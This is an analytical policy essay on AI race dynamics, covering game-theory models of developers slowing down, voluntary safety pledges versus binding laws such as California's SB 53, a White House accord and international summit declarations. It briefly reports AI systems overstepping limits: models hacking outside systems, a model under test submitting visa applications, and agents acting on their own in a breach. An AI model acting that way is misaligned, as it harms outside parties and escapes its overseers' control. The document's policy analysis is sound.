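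Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies' manifestos, sees Anthropic as a market leader proposing rules that suit it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Anthropic wants the government to require the testing and auditing it already does, and that it will revise its proposals when they get in its way. Karpf grants that Amodei probably means what he writes. But Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and its worries had not delayed the sale.

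Karpf doubts that evaluators can work inside AI companies the way examiners work inside banks. The law puts examiners there and can punish the bank. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill, and earn a fraction of what its employees do, may soften their findings or apply for a job there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

Karpf's accusation that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself quickly became outdated. The November essay proposes that government should be able to block both the release and the internal use of dangerous models, and it warns that one defecting company is enough to put the public at risk. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. A rule is not bad just because its supporters benefit from it. For example, once American companies could no longer pay bribes, they had commercial reasons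 to want foreign rivals under the same ban, and the ban was still worth having.

Anthropic's response to rules that burden it more than its rivals would help separate the two explanations. A requirement to publish risk assessments adds little work for Anthropic, which already writes them. A waiting period before a new model can help build the next one would most restrict the company with the best model, so if Anthropic supported a strict version in Congress, that would be hard to explain as a leader protecting its position. Its conduct when it falls behind would be even stronger evidence, since the November delay came while it was ahead.

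Hiring records could test the claim that competition for recruits drives imitation. If it does, rivals should copy the practices that candidates can see, after losing candidates over them, even when no law or government deal is expected. Companies that recruit from the same pool as Anthropic should also copy more than those that do not. Altman's promise in September came before the White House accord and looks like a response to a competitor. The narrower programme came after the accord, and OpenAI linked the two.

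The early record on auditor capture is better than Karpf expected. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's November review again went further than the company had. An auditor trying to please Anthropic would probably have written neither review, but Anthropic can still withdraw METR's access at any time.

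## If some AI developers slow down, do the others follow?

A developer gives up little by letting evaluators in, but it can lose its lead by slowing down. No large developer has slowed for long enough to show how its rivals would respond, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models. The models differ on whether others follow when one developer slows down, mostly because they use different assumptions about what rivals can see and how they can react.

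### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 Future of Humanity Institute report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (published as a journal article in 2016), models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

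Suppose that skill ranges from 0 to 1, that every team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, and that no team knows anyone's skill, even its own. Two teams will each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams the risk is 80 percent. A team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and with more rivals it wins less often, so it has less reason to be careful.

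If the teams do know one another's skill, the risk depends on how close the race is. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of up to 0.3 without being overtaken. If it chose 0.4, the runner-up could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.1, and would do so because a small chance of success is better than losing. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead can go no higher than 0.1. With two teams, the average risk is about 67 percent when everyone's skill is public, compared with 50 percent when no team knows any team's skill.

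The teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to one another. The model explains why close rivals cut corners, but it cannot show whether one team's restraint would lead another to hold back.

### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change their development speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutional preparedness, advances steadily but more slowly than the firms' top speed. While both firms are at or below the threshold, neither is in danger. Once either goes above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

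Racing means both firms always go at top speed. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may race for a while, then waits for its rival or the threshold to catch up. Once the firms are level and at the threshold, they advance together at the threshold's speed. So even when the firms cooperate, the rival does not slow down as soon as the leader does.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of danger that would make racing from the threshold as harmful as it is under the actual, rising danger. Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and the threshold moves at half the firms' top speed. A firm that races then progresses half a unit more per period than one that keeps pace with the threshold. If both race, each gains 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 in extra profit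 growth. If only one races, it gains 0.5 × 2 = 1.

| Effective hazard | Stable strategies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | Both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Both prefer to pace together, but each will race against a rival that always races |
| Above 1 | Pacing only | Even against a rival that always races, a leader gains by staying at the threshold for a while |

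Fudenberg and Koh worked through a case in the middle range, with a hazard of 0.9 and one firm slightly ahead. If the leader expects its rival to pace after catching up, it slows down and the two stay safe from then on. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns about 1.5 percent less by slowing temporarily than by racing throughout, so a profit-maximising leader keeps racing. As in the ten-actor example with a members' gain, either everyone holds back or nobody does, depending on what they expect the others to do.

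Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If the threshold moved at nine tenths of top speed, the cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, because the firms would gain less by racing. But pacing has to start in time. If the firms are already far above the threshold, they race even under the pacing strategy, because they would lose too much growth and remain exposed to the danger while they waited for safety to catch up.

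*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion for two sides that each choose once between building and pausing. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, building while the other side pauses is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is below 10 percent. Above that, each side prefers to pause if it is sure the other will. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms count only their lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Managers who also cared about the people harmed would slow down at a lower level of risk.

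### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

A developer's best internal model is often months ahead of anything it has released. Fudenberg and Koh added this delay to their theoretical model by letting each firm see its rival's progress only after a fixed lag.

Suppose the lag before a firm detects that its rival is racing is six months, and the threshold moves at half of top speed. A firm that secretly races for those six months is three months of full-speed work ahead of where it should be when its rival finds out. The rival can race in response but cannot close the gap. When the danger is in the middle range, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. When the danger is lower, they race whatever the lag, and when it is higher, they can pace even if the lag is long.

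Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model could use it only to judge how much safety to give up. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use it to punish a rival that breaks away. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag in detecting a breakaway, which further supports the first step of Amodei's proposal. But this works only if rivals learn what the evaluators see. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's pace in November, though without most of the underlying evidence.

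### The prize and the shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for research into stronger models, and that share stays fixed for the whole period. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A disaster at any of the three developers destroys the value of all three.

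The developers also compete for a commercial prize, such as market leadership, worth half of the industry's final value. If three developers are level, each has a one in three chance of winning it. If one is a year ahead and the other two are level with each other, the leader's chance is 55 percent.

If one of three developers finishes a month later, the value of its stake falls by about 0.25 percent because later profits are worth less, and by another 2.5 percent because its odds of winning the prize are worse. The delay reduces the danger only from its own models, which make up a third of the industry's total. None of the three would therefore choose to delay alone unless the greater safety from a month's delay by all three would raise the stake's value by about 8.3 percent. If a common rule delayed all three together, nobody's odds would change, and a gain of 0.25 percent would be enough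 to justify the delay.

| Situation | Share of computing power for research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

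The 18 months and the 75 percent are scenario judgments that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind "AI 2027". Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of competition to produce that figure. The results for the common rule come from the model. Its research share of 0.06 percent is less of a halt than it looks, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months it would have grown almost 3,000-fold, so 0.06 percent of it would be more than a developer's entire stock at the start. Growth at that rate for nearly six years is a bold assumption.

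### When one developer slows alone

Gan also calculated what happens if one developer adopts the slow pace of the common rule and the other two choose their own. Those two cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Milder restraint by one developer achieves a similar fraction of the reduction from an equally strict common rule. If one developer cuts its research share to 10 percent, the other two cut theirs to 46 percent and the probability falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three cut to 10 percent.

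Most of the benefit comes from the pioneer's own restraint. Even if the other two did not react, its slowdown would lower the probability to about 61 percent. The rivals slow a little because the pioneer has almost dropped out of the contest, which leaves each of them with nearly an even chance of winning and slightly less to gain from a further head start.

If one developer slows down slightly, its rivals might speed up. Gan found that their reaction depends on how large the prize is compared with what a developer is worth without it. With three developers, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times that value and speed up if it is less. In the main scenario, it is exactly three times. By the same formula, with two developers the rival always slows down too, while with four, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than eight times that value. Restraint should therefore spread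 more easily among fewer developers.

The White House accord sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model. This follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, because audits do not change what a developer gains by being early. But if audits led every developer to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though developers would raise their research share to 75 percent. Gan did not model how well the accord's audits and oversight would work.

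Open publication would slow developers much more. If each one published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have to take into account all the danger its research created, because its work would advance everyone's models. They would then all choose the pace of the common rule without being told to. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, which would restore part of the race. Foreign rivals could also read the findings. Gan considers only the danger of AI escaping its developers' control, not misuse, which open publication could make easier.

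### Which results survive other assumptions

In every case Gan reported, the developers race faster than a common rule would allow. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the rule extends that period to 84 months and again leaves a risk of about 4 percent.

Gan's explanation of the race is less secure. The prize accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule in the main scenario, but only 44 percent when the full-speed risk is 25 percent. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, developers do not settle on the 50 percent research share that Gan assumed, however strong the competition. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but they do not assume a race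 at full speed, so the comparable figure should be higher.

The benefit of delay depends on how much safety researchers learn in the extra time. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow the developers. Gan's published checks do not repeat the calculation for one developer slowing alone, so the 27 percent figure comes only from the main scenario.

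The model also leaves out what developers earn from customers along the way. A developer that cut research from 50 to 5 percent of its computing power would have nearly twice as much left to sell, which would make restraint cheaper. But its customers might leave for a rival's better AI model.

### Why the models disagree

Both models show that firms can do better by slowing together, and that a firm may lose by slowing when it expects its rivals to race. They differ on whether one firm's slowdown can change what its rivals do later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can hold back as long as the other does, and return to racing if the other stops doing so. In Gan's model, developers set their research share once, so they cannot make restraint conditional or punish a rival that cheats. Gan acknowledges that letting strategies change over time could alter the results.

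The two models also make different assumptions about where danger comes from. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it depends only on the more advanced firm, so a leader that stops at the threshold removes the danger until its rival passes it. In Gan's, every developer's AI models add to the danger, so a careful leader can remove only its own share. Gan's assumption seems more accurate for accidents and break-ins, since an AI model does not have to be the most advanced to hack into a company. Fudenberg and Koh's fits better if the main danger comes from abilities that only the most advanced AI models have.

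Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more optimistic about commitments by a single firm. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, they found that if one firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. A government project that puts safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect. But the paper also found that more firms make the race riskier. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even when they expect that succeeding would leave them worse off, because a rival's disaster would hurt them anyway.

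### When one country slows

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar model to two countries, with the follower six months behind. At first, the follower gets about 80 percent of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader pauses, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

In this scenario, a 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. A pause by both countries lowers it only slightly further, to 27 percent. But this result assumes that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them completes the period safely. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, the leader's pause lowers the probability only from 99 percent in a race to 94 percent.

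A pace that suits American companies may be too slow for the United States. If the companies adopted the 0.06 percent research share, the follower would overtake them after about 14 months. Even some milder domestic rules backfire in the model. A cap on monthly risk raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, and a rule that researchers must use AI models several months old raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader late in the period, when AI models are most dangerous, and let a careless follower catch up. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research is a much milder version of the second rule.

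Only an agreement could extend the pause beyond 12 months, and Gan finds that such an agreement gets harder to keep over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it catches up. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it remains worthwhile until nearly month 32, when too little of the pause is left for a cheating country to catch up before it ends.

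Other work questions whether states are bound to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing, and finds that a mutual pause can be stable if the winner's advantage is not too large. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a country that holds back removes one of its rival's reasons to hurry. Gan's model leaves out this effect because the follower's effort does not depend on what the leader does.

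### What real companies would have to do

In both Fudenberg and Koh's model and Gan's, rivals keep going in the first months after a leader slows. The difference appears when the rivals catch up. If they then stopped near the leader's position with no law requiring it, that would be strong evidence for the pacing outcome in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If they went straight past, that would fit Gan's model but also the racing outcome in Fudenberg and Koh's, so it would not show which model is right. Because the leading American developers are so close together, a real slowdown by one of them would soon show whether the others stop or go past.

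Anthropic's six-week delay is probably too short to be that test. Rivals might postpone a training run by six weeks for engineering reasons, or because the same evidence of danger alarmed them. To tell whether companies were copying a rival or reacting to danger, researchers would need a case where one company slowed down after a rival decided to, without a new incident. The share of computing power that each company devotes to research would be more informative than release dates, since rivals would barely change it in Gan's model. Companies do not routinely publish that figure, but embedded evaluators could.

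Heavy spending on computing power is weaker evidence that an AI developer is racing than it seems, because a company that had slowed its research could still use the chips to serve customers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and treats them as a bet on speed. If Anthropic kept the contracts but moved a large part of the capacity from research to customers, that would be real restraint, and its rivals' response would show whether it had spread.

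## Do voluntary AI pledges lead to binding rules or delay them?

In Gan's model, a common rule slows every developer at once, and only a government can impose one on companies that refuse. Pledges might lead to such rules by giving legislators a tested draft for a law that laggards would have to follow. They might also delay rules if companies promise just enough to persuade legislators that no law is needed.

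### Pledging to avoid a law

The theory behind the second view comes from the economics of pollution. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled companies that cut pollution voluntarily to discourage citizens from lobbying for a stricter law. The companies first choose how much to cut. Citizens then decide whether to bear the cost of organising and lobbying. If they do, both sides lobby, and the result becomes the legal standard.

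Suppose a safety law would be worth 30 to the public and a campaign to pass it would cost 20. The public would campaign, for a net gain of 10. If companies first voluntarily adopt measures worth 12, the law would add only 18, which is less than the campaign costs, so the public does not campaign. It ends up with 12 instead of 10, and the companies pay for much less safety than the law would have required.

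Volunteering measures to prevent a campaign makes sense for companies only when the cost of campaigning is neither very low nor very high. At a cost of 35, nobody would campaign, so the companies would not need to volunteer anything. At a cost of 2, they would have to volunteer measures worth 28 to prevent a campaign, so they might as well wait for the law.

American factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation limited them. In their 1998 working paper, Maxwell and colleagues found lower releases in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they took as a measure of the threat of regulation. They used a statistical method that allows for the possibility that heavy pollution itself leads people to join such groups. Some of the fall may instead be due to a federal law that first made companies disclose these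 releases in 1987. King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than other chemical companies in much the same years. If fear of regulation drove the cuts, it did so whether or not companies had signed a pledge.

Maxwell and colleagues concluded that, under certain conditions, self-regulation leaves both companies and the public better off than a lobbying fight would. They did not conclude that it gives society enough protection. Lobbying tends to produce weaker rules than society needs, and self-regulation may protect it even less.

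Their result also assumes that voluntary cuts are binding, as when a company builds cleaner equipment into a plant. That assumption fits factories better than AI, because an AI developer can rewrite a safety policy at any time, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its pledge to pause. In the example, if the companies drop their measures after the public has decided not to campaign, the public is left with nothing unless it then pays the 20 for a campaign.

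Pledges may also fill a gap where no law could pass. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) examines schemes in which a government offers publicity and modest help to companies that meet a goal. These schemes may be weak tools that governments use when opposition has ruled out anything stronger. A pledge used this way doesn't delay a law, because none was going to pass.

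### How safety frameworks became legal duties

The Biden White House called the 2023 pledges "an important bridge to government action". An executive order built on them that October, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but most state bills still use its threshold for frontier AI of more than 10²⁶ calculations in training.

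The European Union went further with its AI Act of 2024, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The act gives little detail on how to do this, so the European Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but those that refuse must show in some other way that they comply with the act.

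Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among about two dozen companies that had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. No leading Chinese developer was among those first signatories.

Meta's refusal therefore gave it much less freedom than staying out of a purely voluntary pledge would have. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply. The first months of enforcement are a poor guide to how strict enforcement will be. For instance,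 the Commission took two years to fine the social network X under the EU's law on online platforms.

In the United States, the states acted first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

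SB 53 makes much of what companies promised at Seoul a legal duty. When xAI released a model above its own limit for dishonesty in August 2025, nobody could rule on its excuse. California's attorney general can now take such a case to court. The Midas Project, the watchdog group for which Gallagher wrote, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, which OpenAI disputed. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face breach also cite the law to argue that OpenAI cannot escape liability on the grounds that its AI agents acted on their own.

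New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Illinois legislators approved a similar bill, S.B. 315, in 2026.

### Did the laws match the pioneers' practice?

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine frameworks, including these laws, the EU code, the Seoul pledge and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. It found four duties in all of them. A developer must have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess each model's risks and take measures to reduce them. The pioneers had already said they did all four. The table shows where the laws and the code differ.

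| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Developer need only disclose whether it used any | Same as California | Required | Required, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, mainly through an existing EU law |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
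| Scale of harm | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Same as California | As little as one death or serious injury |

California and New York set a lower standard for outside evaluation than the most careful companies already meet. OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders test their models. The first draft of New York's bill required all covered developers to do the same, but lawmakers dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. California lawmakers added a similar requirement to their bill in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Illinois is the only state that kept such a requirement.

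Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and put duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy lobbying against it, though his stated objection was that it covered only the largest models. CSIS concludes that the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. SB 53 does not include the central promise companies made in Seoul, which was not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

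The EU code is closer to that promise, since signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. It still lets a developer skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. The penalties differ even more. The maximum EU fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover is $600 million, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

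The main duties in the California and New York laws apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so they probably don't cover most of the eight Seoul signers that published no framework. Estimates by the research group Epoch AI, cited by CSIS, put only three models above the computing threshold as of May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The real number is probably higher, because developers seldom disclose how much computing power they use. Anthropic has published a compliance framework for California's SB 53 even though none of its models is among those three. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

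SB 53 also doesn't stop a company from lowering its own standard. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, it complied with the law by publishing and explaining its new policy. The law forces weak companies to write something down, which improves on a pledge that Z.ai and Mistral could ignore, but companies largely decide what to write.

CSIS is cautious about concluding that the pledges produced the laws just because they came first. It argues that companies, academics, campaigners and legislators developed all nine frameworks together between 2023 and 2025, often with the same people involved. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI research, supported SB 1047 and then led part of the work on the EU code. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the report on which California based SB 53, has since joined Anthropic. The companies' pledges may have served as a draft for the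 laws, but the companies were also involved when legislators decided how much of that draft to keep.

### What the White House accord contains

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is the strongest case for the second view. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, so that it doesn't break into computer systems.
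2. An internal team with enough authority to check that those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor.
4. An independent committee of the board that reviews the company's progress.

A safety team's authority may matter more than its existence. On the day the companies signed, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Staff saw the danger but could not make the company act on it. Under the accord, such a warning could reach an auditor and the board, but neither is required to make it public.

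The accord has no penalties, and Microsoft and Amazon did not join it. Both companies may be laggards only in the sense that they haven't signed. Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia did sign the Dumfries House Principles, ten voluntary principles for AI that grew out of a meeting hosted by King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Companies are easier to sign up to broad principles than to a promise to hire an auditor.

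People at the signing disagreed about what the accord was for. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president's leadership, according to Basu, while Amodei called it a start. Duball described the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continued to oppose, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but saw unanswered questions about how to govern frontier AI.

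Something similar happened earlier in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The White House then considered a formal process that would have required new models with major security implications to be proven safe before release, according to CSIS. Instead, the order Trump signed on June 2 created a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government early access to their models. The government kept the terms confidential, and in September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Trump to publish them.

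This administration uses binding measures as well as voluntary schemes. Ten days after the June order, the government used export controls to bar anyone who was not a US citizen from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. When it saw a threat to national security, it was willing to bind a company within days.

### Are the December deadlines a phase-in?

On October 4 Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee AI. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, would lead it. Its first action followed an incident in which, according to the State Department, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October the task force had adopted its charter, and it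 told developers to report such incidents, warning that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan 2026) reported a deadline in early 2027.

The task force met the six signatories on December 3 and agreed the first dates for carrying out the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed them:

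| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance |

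The accord had no timetable in September but had one nine weeks later, which counts against the idea that the companies signed only to end discussion of the subject. But the commitments are still voluntary, and there is no date by which the auditors must finish. The committee commitment is weaker than the others, because each company only "will aim to have" its committee meet by the deadline, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

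Basel III's 2010 timetable set the final requirement at the start, so investors could hold banks to it long before it applied. The December dates set when companies will hire people, hold a meeting and write standards, but not how strict the standards must be. Each company writes its own, so six companies could meet every deadline with different and undemanding standards.

Several of the steps also require little change from companies that already take them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have had safety teams for years, and OpenAI has presented its embedded evaluators as meeting the accord. The December dates will be a stronger test for Nvidia, which supplies chips to the others, and xAI, which published its Seoul framework six months late.

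If the accord is a phase-in, new dates for results should follow the first ones. The companies would set a date for finished audits, publish at least a summary of what the auditors found, and replace their separate standards with a shared minimum. A company that failed an audit would have to change something, such as delaying a release. If the accord is a postponement, the companies would hire auditors without saying what the auditors may examine, the January standards would stay private, and the task force would respond to each missed deadline by setting a later one. Countries delayed the Basel market-risk rules several times in this way, although each could give a good reason at the time.

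The clearest sign of postponement would come from outside the accord, if officials cited it as a reason to block a law.

### The attempt to override state laws

Officials have been trying to block state AI laws since before the accord existed. In American law, pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In 2025 Congress considered, then dropped, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The administration's AI Action Plan that July proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. That December Trump signed an order to protect companies from what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

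An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration also needs Congress. In March 2026 it published recommendations for a light national law that would override burdensome state laws without creating a new regulator. In July, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* listed the proposal as not enacted. At the end of September, Duball found that Congress was still at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made the House's earlier recommendations obsolete and that consensus was elusive.

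A national law need not weaken existing duties. CSIS thinks the states' experiments could serve as its model, and four of the duties the states share would be a reasonable starting point. If Congress enacted those four duties nationwide, the early pledges would have become a national minimum. If it overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act and relied on the accord instead, unenforceable duties would replace enforceable ones. That would be worse than the outcome in Maxwell and colleagues' theory, where voluntary action only prevents a law that does not yet exist.

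### What the companies ask for, and who would gain

The signatories want different things from Congress, and Anthropic has asked for the most. Its 2025 proposal for legislators covered only the largest developers, mainly required disclosure, and left out rules on protecting a model from theft. By November 2026 Amodei was asking for government power to block models and for a federal minimum that states could exceed, the opposite of the administration's plan.

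In 2023 OpenAI publicly supported licensing for powerful models, but in March 2025 it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would relieve companies of state AI bills. By September 2026 it was pledging at the White House to hire an external auditor, while Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, accused it of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in the states. If Bores is right, OpenAI is behaving as the theory of pre-emption predicts, by accepting an obligation it can drop while resisting the same obligation in law. But a company can have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, such as a badly drafted audit rule, so the test is whether OpenAI supports some other mandatory version.

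Critics of the companies that do want laws say these companies want rules to protect them from competitors. Innes and Sam (2008) note the same motive in pollution control, where a company may cut pollution voluntarily either to deter lobbying for stricter standards or to encourage such standards because they raise rivals' costs. For example, a yearly audit costing $5 million would take 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 percent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million.

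SB 53 largely avoids this problem because its heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue, where the same audit would cost at most 1 percent of revenue. The charge is stronger against a licensing system for every new developer, or against the EU's lower computing threshold, although Mistral signed the code despite being much smaller than its American rivals. But if a small developer, or one that publishes its model's weights, can build something dangerous, a law that exempts small companies won't cover it.

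## Do governments follow the first ones to commit on AI safety?

California can make a developer publish a safety framework, but it cannot bind another country's government, and Chinese developers answer mainly to Beijing. Governments have so far relied mostly on joint declarations for promises that cross borders, and no court enforces these. They have signed six notable declarations since November 2023, enough to see whether more governments joined and whether the promises became more demanding.

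### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, when 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and promised to study the risks together and meet again, but they accepted no deadlines or limits.

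In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further by promising to work on proposals for thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, in time for the next summit. This was the government counterpart of the companies' Seoul pledge. China took part in the summit but did not sign.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that had little to do with catastrophic risk. The United States refused to sign. Britain, which had started the summit series, also refused, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A year later in New Delhi, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed a voluntary declaration that dealt mostly with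 spreading the benefits of AI.

| Declaration | Signatories | US | China | Most specific promise on dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Study the risks together |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Work on shared risk thresholds by the next summit |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes | None of substance |
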